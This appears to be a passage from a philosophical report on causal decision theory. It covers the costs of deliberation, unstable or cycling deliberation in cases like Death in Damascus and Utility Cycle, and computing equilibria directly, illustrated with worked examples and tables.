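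Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which looking is free but does harm. An unmarked clock has a single hand with sixty possible positions, and you can only tell where it points to within one position either way. One bet pays a dollar if the position is odd, another pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, and you can work this out before you look. Good's proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, and here they do. Introspection may well be similar, since an agent near equilibrium who can't tell a credence of 0.49 from one of 0.51 can't tell which city has the higher credence. This does little harm when the two options are nearly tied, but it is one more reason not to assume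 that introspection always helps.

A further exception arises when the decision to look is evidence about the states. Pruss (2026) excludes such cases when he applies the theorem. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that in these cases causal decision theory may recommend against free observations, and may even recommend against using causal decision theory for one's later choices. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz attributes the failure to the act of learning being a symptom of something it does not cause. For example, if people who brood are easier for Death to predict, a man who sits down to think has evidence that Death's book is right about him before he has thought of anything. Maher adds that the recommendation against looking disappears if the agent can control its future choices, presumably because the agent can then commit to doing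 what it would have done without looking.

### Just pick

If thinking gains the man nothing, he can avoid the charge by following Armendt's advice to anyone who foresees a tie, which is to just pick. Every option that survives at equilibrium has the same expected utility there. Someone who picks one of these options at the outset gets that utility in full, while someone who takes n rounds to reach equilibrium and then picks gets it minus nc. Armendt says that others have often noticed this shortcut in conversation.

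The shortcut saves money only if recognizing the tie costs less than deliberating until he reaches it. Armendt admits that recognition takes some thought. Readers of the philosophical literature may spot the pattern at once, others may need a couple of steps, and some will misapply it. He thinks the heuristic is useful enough to justify that risk, and observes that poker between rational players would be very slow if they could not take such chances. With two acts, the test is short. The man finds Damascus better when he supposes that he is certain to go to Aleppo, and Aleppo better when he supposes that he is certain to stay in Damascus. Since the utilities change smoothly with his credence, they must cross somewhere in between, so both cities are still options at equilibrium. This takes two evaluations and no rounds of deliberation. The test doesn't carry over to problems with more acts,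 where some may no longer be options at equilibrium.

Armendt says that his own account, Joyce's and Arntzenius's can all endorse the heuristic, but for his own account this needs some care. If the man's credence in going to Aleppo is 0.6, Damascus is better by 1.6 units by unadorned causal decision theory. If he picks Aleppo then because he has heard that the options will tie later, he is choosing an act that he currently rates as worse. The obvious repair is that resolving to pick changes what he expects to do. If he knows that he picks each option half the time, his credence in going to Aleppo becomes 0.5, which is the equilibrium, so the options now tie.

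This works because the problem is symmetrical. When the ride to Aleppo costs one unit, the equilibrium probability of choosing Aleppo is 7/16. A man who resolves to pick at even odds, and still thinks the book is 90% reliable, rates Damascus at 5 and Aleppo at 4 after paying for the ride, so he has a reason to stay in Damascus. To be indifferent, he would have to pick Aleppo with probability 7/16, and to know that he would have to solve for the equilibrium. Joyce avoids this difficulty because he thinks the equilibrium utilities should guide choice, and they make either city acceptable. For Armendt, "just pick" looks more like a rule of thumb that the theory supports only indirectly.

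### Deciding how long to decide

Working out whether another round is worth c is also thinking, so presumably it carries its own charge. The statistician L. J. Savage worried about this in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires the person to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

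Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, presents the difficulty as a series of problems. In the base problem, D₀, the agent chooses an act. In D₁ it can also choose a procedure for choosing the act, in D₂ a procedure for choosing that procedure, and so on. Each problem improves on the last in the same way, so there seems to be no reason to stop at any of them. For the man in Damascus, D₀ is the choice of city, D₁ includes the number of rounds, and D₂ includes ways of settling on that number.

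Some theorists have tried to solve the whole series by looking for a limit that the problems approach and calling an act rational if the solution to the limit leads to it. Thorstad objects that bounded agents don't face transfinite problems, and that this approach gives the same verdict on an agent's act and on every level of deliberation about it. His example is a puzzle in which a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents. They may be sensible not to check every quick answer, since that would take a lot of effort, and still have reasoned badly this time. A theory in which each level inherits its verdict from the level above can't allow for both. Jon Elster proposed instead that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that deciding what counts as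 satisfactory also takes deliberation.

His own solution is to judge each level separately. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and the same test applies to procedures. Any utility lost by thinking counts against the procedure, not the act. Agents face only the levels at which they can choose, which for most agents are the first few, and they don't have to solve all the levels together. At a high enough level, doing nothing may be best, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and go wrong too often.

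That seems right as an answer to the regress. A man who never asks how long to think has not made an error of infinite order, and if someone asks on his behalf, the answer for any positive c is that he should not think at all. But the answer is this simple because we have not yet assumed that Death knows how the man decides when to stop. If Death knows that, the number of rounds is evidence about what is in Death's book, just as the choice of city is, and the problem of how long to think can be as unstable as the problem of which city to choose. Thorstad allows that any one level may contain an ordinary dilemma, which his separation of levels can keep from multiplying but can't remove.

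### Computing as a move in the game

Computer scientists have studied agents whose rivals do take their thinking into account. Larson and Sandholm's *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000) considers two delivery companies that might pool their parcels and vehicles. Finding the shortest routes is intractable, so each company has a program that improves its solution the longer it runs. At each step until a deadline, a company can work on its own routes, its rival's or the joint plan. One company then makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide the value of pooling. A company's strategy specifies what to compute at each step and what to offer or accept.

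A company that knows it won't be making the offer should work only on its own routes, which it falls back on if it refuses. When neither company knows who will make the offer, some cases with just two steps of computing have no stable pair of definite plans. In those cases, the only equilibrium is for each company to choose at random between spending both steps on the joint plan and spending one on the joint plan and one on its own routes.

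Deadlines of this kind resemble Mary's interruption more than a charge for thinking. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm study bidders who must work out what an item is worth to them. They may compute for as long as they like but pay for every step. A *deliberation equilibrium* is a set of strategies, covering both computing and bidding, in which no bidder can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In some of these equilibria, a bidder pays to work out a rival's valuation before its own, since a rival with a high valuation may make the auction not worth staying in. In the single-item English (ascending) auction, this can happen when bidders pay for computing, but not when computing is free but limited. So whether agents face a deadline or a charge affects what they should think about as well as how long they should think.

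For Skyrms, an equilibrium is the point at which one agent's credences stop changing, and the agent may take forever to reach it exactly. In a deliberation equilibrium, no bidder would do better with a different plan for computing and bidding, given what the others are doing. That plan can be to stop thinking early or not to think at all. This is a good model for an agent that is charged for thinking, and it avoids Skyrms's worry about the agent who never acts, because the agent compares whole plans from the start.

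The regress remains, however, because Larson and Sandholm's agents are charged for computing routes and valuations but not for working out the equilibrium plan. Planning what to compute can take much more work than the computing itself. For the delivery problem with uncertain program progress and a known proposer, Larson and Sandholm give an upper bound on their planning algorithm's running time. The bound multiplies the branching factors of three trees of possible results and raises the product to the power T², where T is the number of steps. With two branches at every point and five steps, it is 8²⁵, or about 4 × 10²². The actual running time may be far lower, and when progress is predictable it grows only with T².

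### A stopping point that Death can foresee

We can treat the man in Damascus and Death as opposing players in such a game. In this report's own illustration, which uses the figures already given, Death knows the man's starting credence, his update rule and the number of rounds after which he will stop. Death always predicts correctly, but one in ten predictions is entered wrongly in the book, so the book remains 90% reliable.

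A man who starts at 0.6 finds Damascus ahead at the start and after every round, because the gentle rule never overshoots. He therefore stays in Damascus wherever he stops deliberating. Death can foresee this and writes down Damascus.

| What the man does | His estimate of his chances when he acts | Share of such men who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 58.0% | 10% |
| Acts after one round | 51.7% | 10% |
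| Acts after two rounds | 50.3% | 10% |
| Picks at equilibrium, in a way Death can foresee | 50% | 10% |
| Picks at equilibrium, in a way Death cannot foresee | 50% | 50% |

Each round of deliberation brings his estimate closer to 50% but doesn't improve his chance of survival. If each round lowers his utility by c, he does worse on average the longer he thinks. If he started at 40%, he would go to Aleppo instead, and Death would write down Aleppo.

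Causal decision theorists usually respond to tables like this one by pointing out that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer, but each would have been a thousand dollars poorer still if they had left the second box. That reply isn't available here, because nine in ten of the men who stay in Damascus would have lived if they had gone to Aleppo. By causal decision theory's own standard, most of them performed the worse act because they had the wrong credences about the book. They treated a 52% or 60% leaning as their evidence when their rule had already settled what they would do. Armendt can truthfully say that each man chose correctly by the credences he had, but this defends only a man who had no way of knowing his own rule.

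Now suppose the man knows this. He predicts that he will stop deliberating with Damascus ahead and stay there, so he is 90% confident that the book names Damascus. Aleppo is then worth 9 and Damascus 1, so he leaves. If Death has followed this reasoning too, the book names Aleppo, but the man can also predict that, and stay. His situation resembles Mary's when she knew that a bell would ring, except that he also chooses how many times to correct for his own prediction. An even number of corrections sends him to Damascus and an odd number to Aleppo. If Death knows the number, the man survives one time in ten either way, and whether he settles on even or odd, he has reason to prefer the other. The choice between even and odd has replaced the choice between the cities, with the same equilibrium at 50%, and the man is also charged for every correction.

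The man would do better if his choice depended on something Death can't foresee. Deliberating for a random number of rounds doesn't help under the gentle rule, because every number leads to Damascus. It would help under the jumpy rule that Skyrms took from Nash. That rule overshoots, which made it look like a poor way to deliberate, but the overshooting is useful here because it puts Damascus ahead at first, Aleppo ahead after one round and Damascus ahead again after two. If the man is equally likely to stop after zero rounds or one, and Death can't foresee which, he survives half the time and is charged c/2 on average.

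Whether causal decision theory recommends that he acquire such a coin depends on when he asks. Before Death writes the book, the man's method of choosing can still influence what Death will write, so an unforeseeable method is worth 5 and a predictable one 1. He should therefore give up as many as 4 units to get the coin. Once the book is written, the coin is worth 5 whatever the man believes. A man who is at 0.6 and trusts his figures thinks that staying put is worth 5.80, so he would turn down the coin even if it were free. This case makes it easier to believe Maher's finding that causal decision theory may recommend against its own later use.

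### When indecision is punished

The coin doesn't help if Death kills anyone who tosses it, as in a case Weirich described in 1985. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, mentions that an agent might be unable to randomize because the world is deterministic or because the penalty for randomizing is heavy. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, objects that Harper's solution works only where mixed strategies are freely available. Armendt regards penalties for randomizing as a restrictive constraint imposed from outside.

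Skyrms considers a penalty of this kind. A demon who is good at predicting people has put money under whichever of two boxes she thinks you will not choose, $1,000 if it is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. She will boil you in oil if she catches you using a mixed strategy. Reed Richter had argued from such cases that causal decision theory is flawed, because a deliberating agent swings between the boxes or drifts into indecision.

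Skyrms thinks people misapply Good's theorem, which compares choosing now with learning something and then facing the same choice. Here the agent who deliberates may end up with a mixed strategy or no decision, and both are worse than either box. If the agent gives any positive probability to ending up in one of those states, deliberation carries an expected loss, and causal decision theory can recommend choosing a box now. With even credences about where the money is, that would be box B, which is worth $550 against $500 for the other box. Skyrms mentions that an agent can guarantee a decision by setting a time limit and letting its state of indecision, treated as a mixed act, decide by default, but against this demon that default would be the worst choice available.

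Two cases from Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, a blog post of 2021, press the point further. Schwarz thinks of indecision as a real state of mind that causes actions, as decisions do, except that which action it causes is a matter of chance. Skyrms values this state at the average of the options the agent is undecided between. As Schwarz points out, the average is wrong if someone can predict how the chance will turn out. (Plommer raised much the same objection to Mary's mixed decision.)

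In the first case, Death predicts straight choices correctly 60% of the time and always predicts correctly what people do out of indecision. A man who decides to go to Aleppo therefore has a 40% chance of living, worth 4 on the scale used above, while a man who remains undecided has no chance in either city, which is worth 0. But neither city is ratifiable, because a man who has decided on Aleppo would rate Damascus at 6. Indecision isn't stable either, because a man who is evenly undecided thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would value a straight decision for either at 5 and staying undecided at 0.

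Schwarz anticipates the reply that equilibrium is just a set of credences, and that no special state of indecision has to lead to action. Arntzenius takes this approach. In Schwarz's second case, Death again predicts acts with 60% accuracy, but Death's sister is also watching, and she kills the man at once if he ends up unsure of what he will do. She looks only at his credences, so the case doesn't depend on how indecision causes action. It seems he should settle on one city and be certain of it, though he would then think the other city better. Under Joyce's illustrative rule, a man who begins certain of Aleppo stays certain however bad it looks. This was a defect of the rule in the original problem, but here it protects him from the sister and leaves him a 40% chance of escaping Death.

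Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should just choose a city, and that it doesn't matter which. Any objection to one city would apply equally to the other, and remaining undecided is much worse. But he isn't sure how to fit this into a general theory. One might say that everything in such a case is forbidden, that decision theory has no verdict, or that it is indeterminate what is permitted. One might also look for a backup rule. Schwarz tentatively suggests one that first assesses groups of options, such as "Aleppo or Damascus", and then permits any option in the best group if no state of indecision within that group is stable. He dislikes the idea of a theory without a verdict because he wants decision theory to supply "an instruction for building an ideal agent", one that connects beliefs and desires to behavior and not only to beliefs about behavior.

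The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that Schwarz's first kind of case does have an equilibrium. Suppose that indecision counts as a third option, on which the man dies whatever the book says. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium however the options are listed, and here there is exactly one, with a probability of one half on each city and zero on indecision. But to Gallow, this equilibrium seems to be the same state of indecision that it gives a probability of zero, so the theory would both require the man to be undecided and forbid it. A defender of equilibrium should therefore deny that indecision is an option. Gallow doesn't defend equilibrium himself, and he counts it against the theory that so much depends on whether indecision is listed as an option.

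Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but held that it can still be the solution to a decision problem. Any theory that allows this, he argued, must count the punishment for indecision. Gallow's proposed equilibrium is an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the two cities' values, and that average leaves out the punishment. Schwarz thought that if the theory models indecision properly, it won't recommend indecision and there will be no contradiction.

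Schwarz seems to have the better argument. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a set of credences at which the two cities tie, but it doesn't determine what happens to a man who holds them. He is certain that he will choose a city outright but has no idea which, much like someone about to pick. His prospects then depend on how Death classifies picking. If a pick counts as a straight choice, he has a 40% chance of surviving. If it counts as a way of resolving indecision, he has none, and this second description fits him rather well, since he has no reason to prefer either city. A man who stops at 0.6 and goes to Damascus because it looks better has made a straight choice for a reason, so he keeps his 40% chance. Gallow's suggestion helps even less against Death's sister, who kills anyone who holds the equilibrium credences.

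## Three or more options: deliberation that cycles or depends on its starting point

In Death in Damascus and Murder Lesion, an agent who stops deliberating early does something she could also have picked after finishing. This is often not true in problems with several equilibria or more than two acts.

### Matching a twin

Two acts are enough for the starting point to matter. Suppose an agent must choose a or b while a twin, who reasons exactly as she does, faces the same choice in another room. She gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. She can't influence the twin, but she is certain that the twin will do whatever she does. If p is her credence that she will choose a, it is also her credence that the twin will, so

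U(a) = 2p
U(b) = 1 − p.

The acts tie when p is 1/3. Above that, a is better, and it looks better the more confident she becomes of choosing it. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls a decision *self-reinforcing* if the agent knows that whichever act she chooses will make things better than the alternative would have. Gallow calls the opposite kind, such as Death in Damascus, *self-frustrating*.

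The twin problem has three equilibria: certainty of a, certainty of b, and the tie at 1/3. The tie is unstable, since an agent who starts slightly to either side of it moves further away. Under Joyce's illustrative update rule, an agent who starts at 0.40 moves to 0.47, 0.61, 0.83 and then 0.98, while one who starts at 0.30 moves to 0.27, 0.21, 0.13 and then 0.04.

Interrupting this agent's deliberation doesn't change what she should do, because any rule that seeks the good moves her credence away from 1/3 and never across it, so the act that is ahead at the start stays ahead. Even the rule that Skyrms took from Nash, which moves in jumps, can't cross 1/3 here. But her starting credence determines whether she ends up with 2 or 1, whereas the man in Damascus had the same prospects at equilibrium wherever he began.

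Defenders of equilibrium disagree about such cases. According to Gallow, the advice that Skyrms and Joyce give depends on the agent's initial act credences, while Arntzenius ranks the equilibria and permits only acts that have positive probability in one of the best. In the twins case, the only such act is a. This is appealing because the agent would rather get 2 than 1. But an agent who is sure that her twin will choose b expects to get nothing by choosing a. Certainty of a is the better equilibrium because it comes with better news about the twin, and causal decision theorists don't usually count such news as a reason to choose an act.

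Podgorski (2022), *Tournament Decision Theory*, gives a clearer case. You can take box A or box B. If a predictor expected you to take A, he put $10,000 in A. If he expected you to take B, he put $1,000 in B and a million dollars in your bank account. Both choices are self-reinforcing, and the equilibrium in which you are certain of B is far richer, but only because of the million, which your choice can't affect. Podgorski prefers A because, if the prediction was correct, taking A leaves you $10,000 better off than taking B would have, while taking B leaves you only $1,000 better off than taking A would have.

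Podgorski's comparison doesn't use act credences, but an agent who starts with equal credence in each act would reach the same answer by following Joyce's rule. In a self-reinforcing choice between two acts, the act with the larger margin needs less initial credence to win. Box A wins from any initial credence above 1/11, and act a wins from any above 1/3.

### Six rounds and back again

With three acts, an agent may never settle. The following example is constructed here to be simple enough to check by hand. An agent chooses among acts 1, 2 and 3, and a predictor has already made a forecast. Each act pays 1 if the predictor expected the next act on the list, counting act 1 as next after act 3, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent's credences about the forecast match her act credences, so if she is 50% confident of doing act 1, she is 50% confident that the predictor expected it. With act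 credences p₁, p₂ and p₃,

U(1) = p₂, U(2) = p₃, U(3) = p₁.

She should always do the act that comes just before the one she most expects to do. In the only equilibrium, she gives each act a credence of 1/3. Suppose she starts with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and follows Joyce's rule.

| Round | Credences in acts 1, 2, 3 | Utilities of acts 1, 2, 3 | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.200, 0.500 | 3 |
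| 1 | 0.484, 0.194, 0.323 | 0.194, 0.323, 0.484 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.300, 0.200, 0.500 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.194, 0.323, 0.484 | 0.323, 0.484, 0.194 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.323, 0.484, 0.194 | 0.484, 0.194, 0.323 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.200, 0.500 | 3 |

Every two rounds, the same three numbers move along by one place. The rule multiplies each credence by the utility of its act and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so the proof takes two lines:

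after one round, the credences are proportional to (p₁p₂, p₂p₃, p₃p₁);
after two, to (p₁p₂·p₂p₃, p₂p₃·p₃p₁, p₃p₁·p₁p₂) = p₁p₂p₃ · (p₂, p₃, p₁).

The same proof applies to any three positive starting credences that aren't exactly equal. The agent returns to them after six rounds, and however many times she repeats the cycle, she gets no closer to equilibrium.

Armendt holds that an agent should act on the credences she has when she stops deliberating. On that view, each of the three acts is uniquely rational for two rounds in every six. Overshooting had a similar effect in Death in Damascus, but there Joyce's rule was gentler and prevented it. In Murder Lesion, Mary could at least rely on the sign of shooting's advantage while its size shrank, whereas here which act is best keeps changing.

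The loop disappears if the agent adjusts her credences continuously. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that Skyrms and Huttegger both assume continuous adjustment, while others, such as Ellery Eells, have developed discontinuous models. In the continuous version of Joyce's rule, each credence grows at a percentage rate equal to its act's utility minus the average utility. The three growth rates therefore add up to

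(p₂ + p₃ + p₁) − 3(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₁) = 1 − 3(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₁).

This sum is zero when the credences are equal and positive otherwise. So the product p₁p₂p₃ keeps rising, and since it is highest when every credence is 1/3, the agent spirals inward to equilibrium.

An agent who works in rounds can approximate this with smaller steps. Adding the same amount to every payoff shrinks the steps, as it did in Death in Damascus. With an extra third of a unit on every payoff, the steps near equilibrium are half as large, and each round removes about 13% of the remaining distance. The agent in the table would then need roughly twenty rounds to come within a percentage point or so of equal credences. With steps a tenth of the original size, she would need about 65. If each round reduces her payoff, she loses something in every one of these rounds, though the extra third of a unit has no bearing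 on which act is better. She could avoid this loss by noticing that the payoffs are symmetric and just picking an act.

### Loops that smaller steps don't cure

*Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2022) describes a close relative of this problem called Utility Cycle. You may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. If a predictor expected you to take A, he left $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If he expected B, the money is in C and the bill is in A, and if he expected C, the money is in A and the bill is in B. He is right 80% of the time, and when he is wrong, he is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two boxes. If a, b and c are your credences in taking each box, then A is worth $70(c − b) to you, B is worth $70(a − c), and C is worth $70(b − a).

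If you think you are most likely to choose A and least likely to choose C, B looks best. As you become more confident that you will choose B, C starts to look best, and after that A does.

Here even continuous deliberation fails to settle under Joyce's rule. The average utility is always zero, because the terms cancel, so each credence's growth rate equals its box's utility. The three rates add up to zero, so the product abc never changes. This product is highest at equal credences, so an agent who starts anywhere else can't get there and instead goes round the same closed loop forever. If she deliberates in rounds, the product falls a little each time and she spirals outwards, however small her steps. The theorem about rules that seek the good does guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but an agent who follows this rule will reach it only if she starts there.

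Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine theories on which what you ought to do at a time can depend on what you believe you will do at that time, a feature they call Decision Dependence. Causal decision theory has this feature, and they argue against it with a three-option problem. Gallow lists their paper among those that discuss decisions like Utility Cycle. Gallow's version makes the complaint intuitive, because causal decision theory requires the agent to take B, then C, then A as her expectations cycle, even though the contents of the boxes stay the same.

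Lauro and Huttegger (2020) reply in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* that two kinds of instability undermine Hare and Hedden's argument. The first, decision instability, is the familiar failure of deliberation to end in the choice of a single act. The second, *structural instability*, comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A model is structurally unstable if small changes to it alter the qualitative course of the process, such as whether it settles or cycles. They conclude that in such cases the decision situation does not fully determine some qualitative features of rational deliberation.

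Utility Cycle illustrates how small the change can be. Suppose you also receive one cent whenever the predictor is right. A calculation like the one above shows that the product abc now falls continually, so continuous deliberation spirals outwards, towards near-certainty of one box after another. If you instead pay a cent whenever he is right, the product rises and you spiral in to equal credences. Both spirals are extremely slow because a cent is tiny compared with the other payoffs.

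This is a strong reply to any argument that relies on where deliberation ends in one exact version of a problem, because a loop that a one-cent fine would remove is not a good reason to reject a decision theory. The reply is weaker against the complaint that the advice keeps changing. An agent who can deliberate only briefly goes most of the way round much the same loop with the cent, with the fine or with neither, and which box she should take depends on when she stops.

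An agent whose credences are only approximate has a further problem. She may know her own leanings to within a percentage point and the payoffs to within a dollar, but a difference of one cent in the payoffs separates deliberation that settles from deliberation that spirals outwards. She therefore can't tell from her model whether her deliberation would ever settle. She also can't predict where on the loop she would be after a long deliberation, because loops near the edge take longer than loops near the middle, so a small error about her starting point grows into a large error about her current position. She can usually tell which box is ahead now, unless two boxes are nearly level. Armendt's advice to act on present credences is therefore easier for her to follow than advice to act on the credences she would eventually reach.

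The result of deliberation can also depend on its path when there are only two acts. Khan examines Huttegger's proposal that an evidential decision theorist can deliberate until her act is no longer evidence about the states, and that she then agrees with the causal decision theorist. In Newcomb's problem, she ends up taking both boxes whatever path her credences follow as the correlation fades. But in a version of Death in Damascus where the journey has a cost, where her deliberation ends depends on that path.

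An agent who reaches equal credences in Utility Cycle and picks a box may still have reason to pay to switch. Gallow imagines that the agent sends an assistant to fetch box A, and that the predictions concern the box the assistant finally takes. Before leaving, the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60 and rules out C. Without C, keeping A is worth 70a − 70 and paying for B is worth 70a − 60. She should therefore pay, whatever her credence, although she could have had B for nothing. The same happens whichever box she picks first, and she loses $60 on average.

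Causal decision theorists can't blame this loss on poor opportunities, as they do in Newcomb's problem, because someone who refused to switch would do better in the same circumstances. Gallow suggests they compare it to a tragedy of the commons within one person, in which a series of individually rational choices is ruinous. In the original choice among three boxes, Gallow recommends indifference whatever the agent's act credences. According to Gallow, Harper treats similar problems as dilemmas in which no option is permissible.

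### Which options are left to pick from

In both cycles every act survives at equilibrium, so an agent who sees this can pick any of them at the outset. In other problems she must first find out which acts survive, and this can take considerable effort.

Solomon discusses a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells called the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes hold $100 between them either way, so their expected utilities add up to 100 and at least one of them is 50 or more. The envelope is therefore never the best option, and if the agent is neutral about risk, deliberation drives her credence that she will take it to zero.

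She could easily miss this if she only watched her credences. Suppose she starts with a credence of one-third in each option. Under Joyce's rule, the odds that she takes the envelope fall by a fifth in each round, so after five rounds she is still 14% confident that she will take it. If she picks at the outset, she takes the envelope one time in three, and each time she does, she gives up $10 by equilibrium standards.

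With two acts, it was enough to suppose that one is certain to do each act in turn and see which then looks best. With three, this shortcut can wrongly rule out an act. In a variant of the Frustrater case, the envelope holds $60, and each box holds $70 if he predicted the envelope. The envelope isn't best on any of the three suppositions. Yet if the agent is evenly divided between the boxes, each box has an expected value of $50, so the envelope is better than both. With a perfect predictor, her only equilibrium makes her 50% confident of taking the envelope.

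Which options survive can also depend on her attitude to risk. In the original problem, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Solomon considers an agent who squares the probabilities of doing better, as the cautious Mary did. At equilibrium she is indifferent among all three options and about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the rational choice in any case, and the average winnings support their view. If the predictor's errors fall equally on the other two options, people who take a box average $7.50. A risk-neutral agent who just picks, and carelessly leaves the envelope among her options, therefore does better on average than one who correctly removes it.

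Stopping early is more costly in Three Doors, an example from Gallow. You are sure to gain $100 if you open door P and lose $100 if you open door X. Door Q has $101 behind it if a predictor expected you to choose X, and otherwise nothing. You are certain that he predicted correctly. If you are 99.5% confident that you will choose X, then Q is worth about $100.50 to you, slightly more than P. If you are interrupted at this point, you should open Q by Armendt's rule, but you will find nothing there because the predictor will have expected you to choose Q.

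One round of Joyce's rule corrects her. With X's outcome set to zero, her credence in X drops to zero, and P moves ahead by $100. Her starting point is strange, since few people are nearly certain that they are about to throw away $100. But the example shows that an interrupted agent can't always rely on the reassurance available in Murder Lesion.

Hopeless options also cause trouble for opponents of the equilibrium view. Podgorski considers a simple rival theory that scores an option by calculating its value on the supposition that you choose each available option in turn, then adding up the results. In a version of Death in Damascus where the man prefers to die in Aleppo, Aleppo scores 1,200 and Damascus 1,000. Podgorski then adds a trip to Babylon, which is sure to end in torture and death. If Death expects the man to go there, Death waits in Aleppo. Aleppo's score rises to 1,300 and Damascus's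 to 2,000, so adding an option that nobody would take reverses the theory's recommendation. Deliberation does better because the man's credence that he will go to Babylon falls to zero, and he reaches the same equilibrium as before, with 55% credence that he will go to Aleppo.

### Dionysos in Damascus

The option that passes the tests is sometimes the one that looks craziest. In a case from Schwarz, a man can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. The god Dionysos has probably foreseen where the man will end up, even if he ends up there through indecision. If Dionysos foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in that city to involve the man in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he foresaw Homs, he will release a toxic gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god is in Homs and will torture the man if he goes there.

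| | Dionysos foresaw Aleppo | Dionysos foresaw Damascus | Dionysos foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable choice, because a man who has decided on Aleppo would rather be in Damascus, and vice versa, but a man who has decided on Homs expects gas everywhere else. Staying undecided between Aleppo and Damascus isn't stable if Dionysos foresees how the indecision will end. If Dionysos is never wrong, indecision is worth −1, while deciding outright on either city looks worth −0.5. Schwarz thinks going to Homs is the only equilibrium, though he isn't entirely sure.

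The result changes if an equilibrium is just a set of credences, as Arntzenius holds, with no separate value for the state of indecision. Let h be the man's credence that he will go to Homs, let him divide the rest evenly, and suppose again that Dionysos is never wrong. Then

U(Aleppo) = U(Damascus) = −0.5 − 24.5h
U(Homs) = −10 − 10h.

The three options tie when h is about 0.66. Deliberation leads to Homs if h starts above that value, and to an even split between Aleppo and Damascus if it starts below. A man who starts out equally inclined to all three cities therefore avoids Homs. The problem has the same structure as the twin problem, with Aleppo and Damascus together taking the place of one act.

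Schwarz can still see a case for going to Homs. Like people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the man can say that he wishes Dionysos had thought him irrational and left him better options, but that the gas is ready and Homs is now the best place to be. Schwarz also feels that the man would be crazy to go. The objection to Aleppo applies equally to Damascus, and both are much better than being tortured. Schwarz's tentative backup rule, which assesses groups of options first, would let the man choose either Aleppo or Damascus. If he supposes that he will choose one of those two, they are worth −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10.

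Gallow, in a comment on Schwarz's post, also favors Aleppo or Damascus, but for a reason that depends on the exact payoffs. Gallow thinks one should choose the option that gives the best news about the difference one is making. If the man goes to Homs, he will think he has made things 5 units better than if he had gone to either of the other cities. If he goes to one of those, he will think he has made things 9 units better than if he had gone to Homs. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the first figure would be 10, and Gallow would favor Homs.

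*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) sets out the theory behind this verdict. The theory ignores news about how good things were before the agent acted, and its advice doesn't depend on act credences. It sends a man to be tortured because the gas was made worse, which may seem odd, but the same change can also alter the outcome in the credence model. There it lowers the tie point from 0.66 to 0.49, so a man who began 50% inclined towards Homs would change his destination too.

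An interruption could even help the man. Suppose he has to act while his credences are 0.5 for Aleppo, 0.3 for Damascus and 0.2 for Homs. Damascus is worth −5.3 to him, Aleppo −5.5 and Homs −12, so he stays in Damascus and probably suffers the orgy. If he had waited for a decision he wouldn't want to reverse, he would have gone to Homs, and Dionysos would have had the gas ready.

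## The absent-minded driver: computing an equilibrium directly

Deliberating in rounds takes time, and in some problems it never settles. An agent that could calculate its equilibrium credences in advance would not need the rounds. The absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, is simple enough to solve this way by hand.

A man is driving home at night on a highway with two exits. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a dangerous part of town and is worth 0. If he passes both, he stays at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't plan to take only the second. He can only choose a probability c of driving on at whichever exit he has reached.

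What the driver expects to do is evidence about where he is. If he is sure that he always exits, he never reaches the second exit, so he must be at the first and should drive on. If he is sure that he always drives on, he is equally likely to be at either exit. Exiting is then worth 2 and driving on 1, so he should exit. This makes the problem unstable, like Death in Damascus.

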